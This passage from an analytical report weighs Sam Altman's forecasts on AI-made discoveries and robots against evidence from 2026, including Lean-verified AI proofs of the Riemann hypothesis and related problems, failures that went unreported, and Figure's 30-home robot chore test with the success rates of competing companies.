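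A formal proof can mislead if it proves a slightly different statement from the one people care about. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) therefore covers both the statement and the proof. Volunteers used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard version of the hypothesis, ran the proof through several checkers in different programming languages, and certified it within a day. Sutherland (2026) also reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof.

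In October OpenAI had also released hundreds of AI-generated solutions to other long-standing questions. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that many mathematicians were unhappy with such announcements because they felt AI companies bypassed the field's usual review of new proofs and didn't discuss their work openly.

### How much people contributed

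People chose all of these problems, and they did more than that in some cases:

| Result | What people did besides choosing the problem |
|---|---|
| Unit distance | Improved the write-up after the model had produced the proof in one attempt |
| Ten results | Prepared the manuscripts, with the model's help |
| Navier–Stokes | Moved agents from other problems and used Codex to pass ideas between groups |
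| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge worked with Claude, which "far outpaced" him near the end |

AlphaEvolve needed much more help. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would steer it toward valid solutions. Compared with that, the human share of the work fell a great deal in a year.

Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof, believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. If she is right, the model's achievement is less mysterious, because its advantage was partly that it took little effort to try it on a problem most people thought hopeless.

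### The failures nobody counted

When OpenAI published its ten results, Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news on how many other problems it had tried without success. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that "we did try other major problems without success".

Failed attempts don't matter on the weak reading, because they can't make a checked proof wrong, but they matter a lot on the strong reading, which requires reliability. They also raise the cost of each solution. At $2,000 for ten solutions, each cost about $200. If OpenAI had tried a thousand problems at $200 each and solved only these ten, each solution would have cost $20,000. Willison took the $2,000 to be the cost per problem, which would raise that figure to $200,000. Even that could be a bargain for a problem that had been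 open for decades, but a system that failed on 99% of problems wouldn't be reliable enough to meet the strong reading.

Some evidence suggests that the successes weren't flukes. Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within a day. But he already knew that an AI could solve these problems, so the result doesn't show how often a model would succeed on an unsolved problem.

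### Proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof, and that a proof without understanding lacks much of what mathematicians want. The Riemann proof illustrates their point. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent advocate of Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

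Mathematicians have started working on the missing explanation. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide within two days with the help of three AI systems. But Rubinstein (2026) acknowledges in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Experts have made more progress with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that AI proved earlier in the fall. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that they had unpacked that proof, unlike other recent ones.

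If an insight has to improve someone's understanding, the unit distance disproof qualifies but the Riemann proof doesn't yet. Bloom judged that the disproof had taught mathematicians something about the problem, though he gave only "a moderated yes" because it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. He then co-wrote a paper showing that the well-known sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers, and OpenAI lists that paper among the work its unit distance disproof inspired. Altman's forecast therefore holds under this stricter definition too, but with fewer examples.

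### Beyond mathematics

None of this settles whether AI can make discoveries in biology, chemistry or physics. A mathematical idea can be proved entirely on a computer, while a claim about a drug or a material has to be confirmed by experiment. Judgment also matters more in those fields, and METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful.

The clearest physics result of early 2026 was close to mathematics. In February OpenAI published a paper in which GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for interactions that physicists had long assumed were impossible between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. According to eWeek, researchers at Harvard and Cambridge verified the formula, but their check was theoretical and did not involve a measurement.

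In an earlier example from biology, Google and Yale University reported in October 2025 an AI model's prediction that the drug silmitasertib, combined with a low dose of an immune protein, would make some tumor cells more visible to the immune system. Laboratory tests on human cells supported the prediction. However, researchers had trained the model specifically on data from individual cells, and a result in laboratory cells does not show that the treatment would work in patients.

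Altman said in August 2025 that science requiring new experiments would be slower, and in December 2026 he was still unsure how much physical experiments would slow progress. He did not mention experiments in his June forecast, and the mathematical results of 2026 went far beyond what he had predicted there. OpenAI's later forecast of "very small discoveries" was also much too cautious. Altman's August bet on a significant scientific discovery outside mathematics is still open and runs until late 2027.

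## Robots: where things stand before 2027

Altman forecast that robots able to do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027. It is too early to score that forecast, but companies have already tested and sold many of the robots it could apply to.

### What was left to predict

By June 2025, several kinds of machine already fitted Altman's description, including welding arms, robot vacuums, robots that carried shelves around warehouses, and Waymo's driverless taxis, which had paying passengers in several American cities. The taxis are the strongest example, because a city street is much messier than a factory. But each of these machines does one job. The forecast predicts something new only if it refers to general-purpose robots, which can do many different jobs in unfamiliar places.

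Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) explains why robots that tidy homes are hard to build. Most commercial robots stay in one building, where people have decided in advance what the objects are and where they go. A home robot has to pick up plates it has never seen and determine that dirty clothes belong in the hamper, not on the bed.

The baseline test is a problem even for the narrower forecast. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, published π0.5 on 22 April 2025, seven weeks before Altman's essay. It had tested robots in homes that were not in the training data, asking them to put away dishes, make beds and clean bedroom floors. The robots managed a variety of these tasks, although the company acknowledges that the model often chose the wrong action or moved badly. On the weak reading, general-purpose robots therefore already existed. It was still uncertain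 how reliable they would become and whether anyone would pay for their work.

### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Figure's *Helix* describes another, which the California company Figure built for its humanoid robots.

When someone tells the robot to put a bag of cookies in a drawer, the instruction goes to a large network that has already learned from images and text on the internet. This network also receives the camera image and the position of the robot's wrists and fingers. Seven to nine times a second, it condenses the information relevant to the task into a list of numbers. A second network, about a ninetieth of the size, combines the latest list with newer camera images and sets targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200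 times a second. It sends 22 to 29 commands for every update from the large network, so the hand can adjust to a slipping bag before the next update arrives. The small network also estimates how much of the task is complete, which makes it easier to string several tasks together.

Figure trained the two networks together on about 500 hours of teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. It used another AI model to label each clip with the instruction that would have produced the robot's actions. Training then reduced the difference between the networks' predicted movements and the operator's actual ones. This method, called imitation learning, does not directly reward the robot for finishing the chore.

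The first Helix controlled only the upper body. Walking makes control harder, because lifting something shifts the robot's balance and stepping changes what it can reach. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, added to turn targets for every joint into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keep the robot upright. The network learned in simulation to copy more than 1,000 hours of human movement and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

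Figure's main demonstration of Helix 02 was a four-minute video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher, which took 61 separate actions. One successful video is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that completed each action 99% of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes would still get through all 61 in 54% of attempts.

### From one factory to thirty homes

Physical Intelligence did publish success rates. In one test, its π0.5 model had to move named objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer, and it succeeded 94% of the time. Without the training data from fixed robot arms in many other homes, the rate fell to 31%. The company also found that after training in about 100 places, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. But these scores are averages over parts of a task, so a robot that puts away 13 of 14 objects scores 93% without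 finishing the job.

Figure's best-known commercial work was much more repetitive. Its Figure 02 robots handled more than 90,000 parts at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and contributed to over 30,000 cars, or about three parts per car, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). This shows that a humanoid can keep up a factory job for a long time, but older robots already did well in controlled places like car factories. Figure has since claimed eight-hour shifts for robots running Helix 02. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI demonstrates Helix-02 humanoid robots on 8-hour shifts* points out that this does not establish how much of each shift was continuous work.

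The homes came in September 2026. "We rented 30 homes in the Bay Area", wrote Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announcing a test of the new Helix 2.5 model. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. The Chinese technology site GeekPark gives the full results in 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026):

| Chore | What counted as success | Trials completed |
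|---|---|---|
| Tidying | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | Pillows and cover in place | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Trials received no credit for partial success, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety or time ran out. This standard is much stricter than Physical Intelligence's. If success with one toy didn't affect success with another, a 40% chance of collecting about 14 toys implies a success rate of about 94% per toy.

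Figure calls the test "zero-shot", meaning only that the homes and objects were new to the robots. The term usually means that a system does something without any training for it, but Figure had trained the robots on all three chores elsewhere and adapted a separate version of the model for each one.

### What a company's own test can show

Figure blinded the evaluation, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports, and kept the model fixed throughout each chore's trials. There were also too many trials for a brief run of luck to explain the result. If all 420 were independent, the 95% interval around the success rate would run from about 52% to 61%. It should be somewhat wider, because trials in the same home involve the same furniture and so aren't fully independent.

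But Figure also picked the homes, the chores and the time limits. GeekPark's writer thought the homes looked like 30 well-lit show apartments. The robot was also slow. In Figure's video it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), and a person handed it the basket in the tidying sequence. So the test is good evidence that Helix 2.5 can do these chores in new places. It is much weaker evidence of how often the robot would succeed in a cluttered family home, and no evidence about chores Figure didn't try.

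The comparison with 9% also needs care. An otherwise identical model without Index completed about 9% of the trials, or 8% in Fox's account. Index, which Helix 2.5 learned from first, is a collection of recordings of people going about ordinary activities. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of experience every second. At that rate, Index grows by 500 hours, the size of the first Helix's whole training set, in about a quarter of an hour.

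That model had learned only from the chore data, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains, whereas Helix 02 had started from a network already trained on images and language. The jump from 9% to 56% therefore shows that recordings of people are far better than no earlier training, but not how much better they are than the usual starting point.

### The argument over 56%

Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, responded that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization, and that Figure's robot had failed 183 times. At Figure's overall success rate, a robot that made the bed every morning would fail about three days a week. Sunday had reported folding 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Each of its trials was a single garment, so the fair comparison is with Figure's rate per towel, which works out to about 89%. That makes the gap much smaller, although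 the two companies used different items and rules.

Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoid systems, praised Figure for publishing the numbers but took them as proof that imitation learning can't generalize. In his view, a system generalizes only if it works in a new place every time.

The evidence supports Zhao's criticism better than Ensslen's. With half as much chore data, Helix 2.5 did as well in 30 new homes as Helix 02 had done at a single site where Figure had collected training data. If unfamiliar surroundings were the main problem, the success rate should have been much lower in the new homes. Similarly, Physical Intelligence's model nearly matched one trained in the test home. Both results suggest that robots now do almost as well in new places as in familiar ones, and that they fail mostly because they are still unreliable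 everywhere.

Figure says more data will make its robots reliable. It trained models on one, two, four and eight units of Index data, and each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. The trend in the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how much better robots will get at finishing chores as these prediction errors shrink. Figure has committed an initial $3.5 billion to computing power, which will start to become available only in the second half of 2027. If the robots need that much computing to become reliable, most of the improvement will come too late for Altman's forecast.

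Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, defended such demonstrations on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said the aim of folding a T-shirt was to confirm that "the basics are kind of solid", and that what people really want is a robot they can put in charge of all sorts of housework. He thought that was about five years away, an optimistic estimate that still doesn't support the strong reading of 2027.

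### The person behind the robot

Teleoperation makes it harder to judge what robots can do on their own, because a robot that folds laundry under a person's control looks much like one that does it alone. When the company 1X opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have its own staff guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't yet learned. This gets the customer's chores done and gives 1X training data, but those chores still require human labor.

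Remote help may not be temporary. Robotics executives on the podcast All-In said teleoperation was changing from a training method into a permanent part of the product. This can still make economic sense if the robots need help only occasionally. If a robot needs help for a tenth of its working time, one operator can look after at most ten robots, and fewer if several get stuck at once. A robot that needs help half the time mostly lets a person do the job remotely.

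### Robots shipped and robots working

Humanoid sales have grown quickly. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The exact numbers are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reported that for the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted about 22,000, another firm counted 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone.

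Most of these robots were not doing the kind of work Altman's forecast suggests. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 appears in 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*:

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and data collection | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Guiding visitors and retail | 19% | 4,200 |
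| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. The number doing useful work was probably lower, since some would have been in trials or still being set up. Dancing robots also do paid work, but they can replay preplanned movements, so their use is weak evidence of whether robots can cope with the unexpected. The third quarter's growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places.

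There are some signs of real industrial demand. The Chinese company Agibot has robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Galbot, also Chinese, passed an acceptance test in March on a line at the battery maker CATL. Its industrial model has two arms and moves on wheels. UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, raised its 2026 shipment target for industrial humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

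Figure, by comparison, had built just over 350 of its current robots by September, though it has run some of the most ambitious tests in homes. The two largest sellers, Agibot and Unitree, sell many of their robots for shows, teaching and research. Shipment totals and test results therefore mostly describe different machines, and combining them would make robots look more useful than they are. Safety rules also hold back larger deployments. The executives on All-In considered certification for working beside people without barriers the main obstacle in warehouses and shops.

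### Altman's estimate from July 2026

In July 2026, on the podcast Invest Like the Best, Altman said he expected a ChatGPT-like moment for robots in two to three years, or between mid-2028 and mid-2029, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*. He meant a moment when ordinary people could try a capable robot for themselves, as they had with ChatGPT, instead of watching a video or trusting an expert.

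Altman was probably talking about a different event rather than a delay of a year or two. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was on sale in 2020, and companies were paying to write advertising copy with it long before ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022. If robots first arrive in 2027 and a similar gap of about two and a half years follows, they would reach the public around 2029 or 2030, so the two forecasts can both be right.

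The July estimate is harder to reconcile with the strong reading, because if Altman expected robots to work reliably in unfamiliar places during 2027, he would be unlikely to expect the public to wait until at least mid-2028 to try one. His guess at Sequoia that robots would create serious economic value in 2027 could still come true in factories, where the public would hardly notice them.

### What to look for in 2027

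| Version of the forecast | What would satisfy it in 2027 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal wording | Any robot doing a useful job outside a laboratory | Already true in June 2025 |
| Weak reading, for general-purpose robots | One robot finishing a household chore in a new home without remote control | Already true in April 2025 |
| Strong reading | Robots finishing at least 95% of varied chores for ordinary customers, without remote control | 56% on three chores in Figure's own test |
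| Serious economic value | Customers ordering thousands more robots after finding that their work is worth the cost | About 4,000 shipped to factories and warehouses in half a year, some probably for trials |

The 95% threshold is arbitrary and not especially demanding, since a robot that made the bed every day would still fail about once every three weeks. An outside test would be more convincing than another company video, particularly if it recorded how often a person had to step in per hour of work. For the economic version, the best evidence would be repeat orders from customers who had used the robots for several months.
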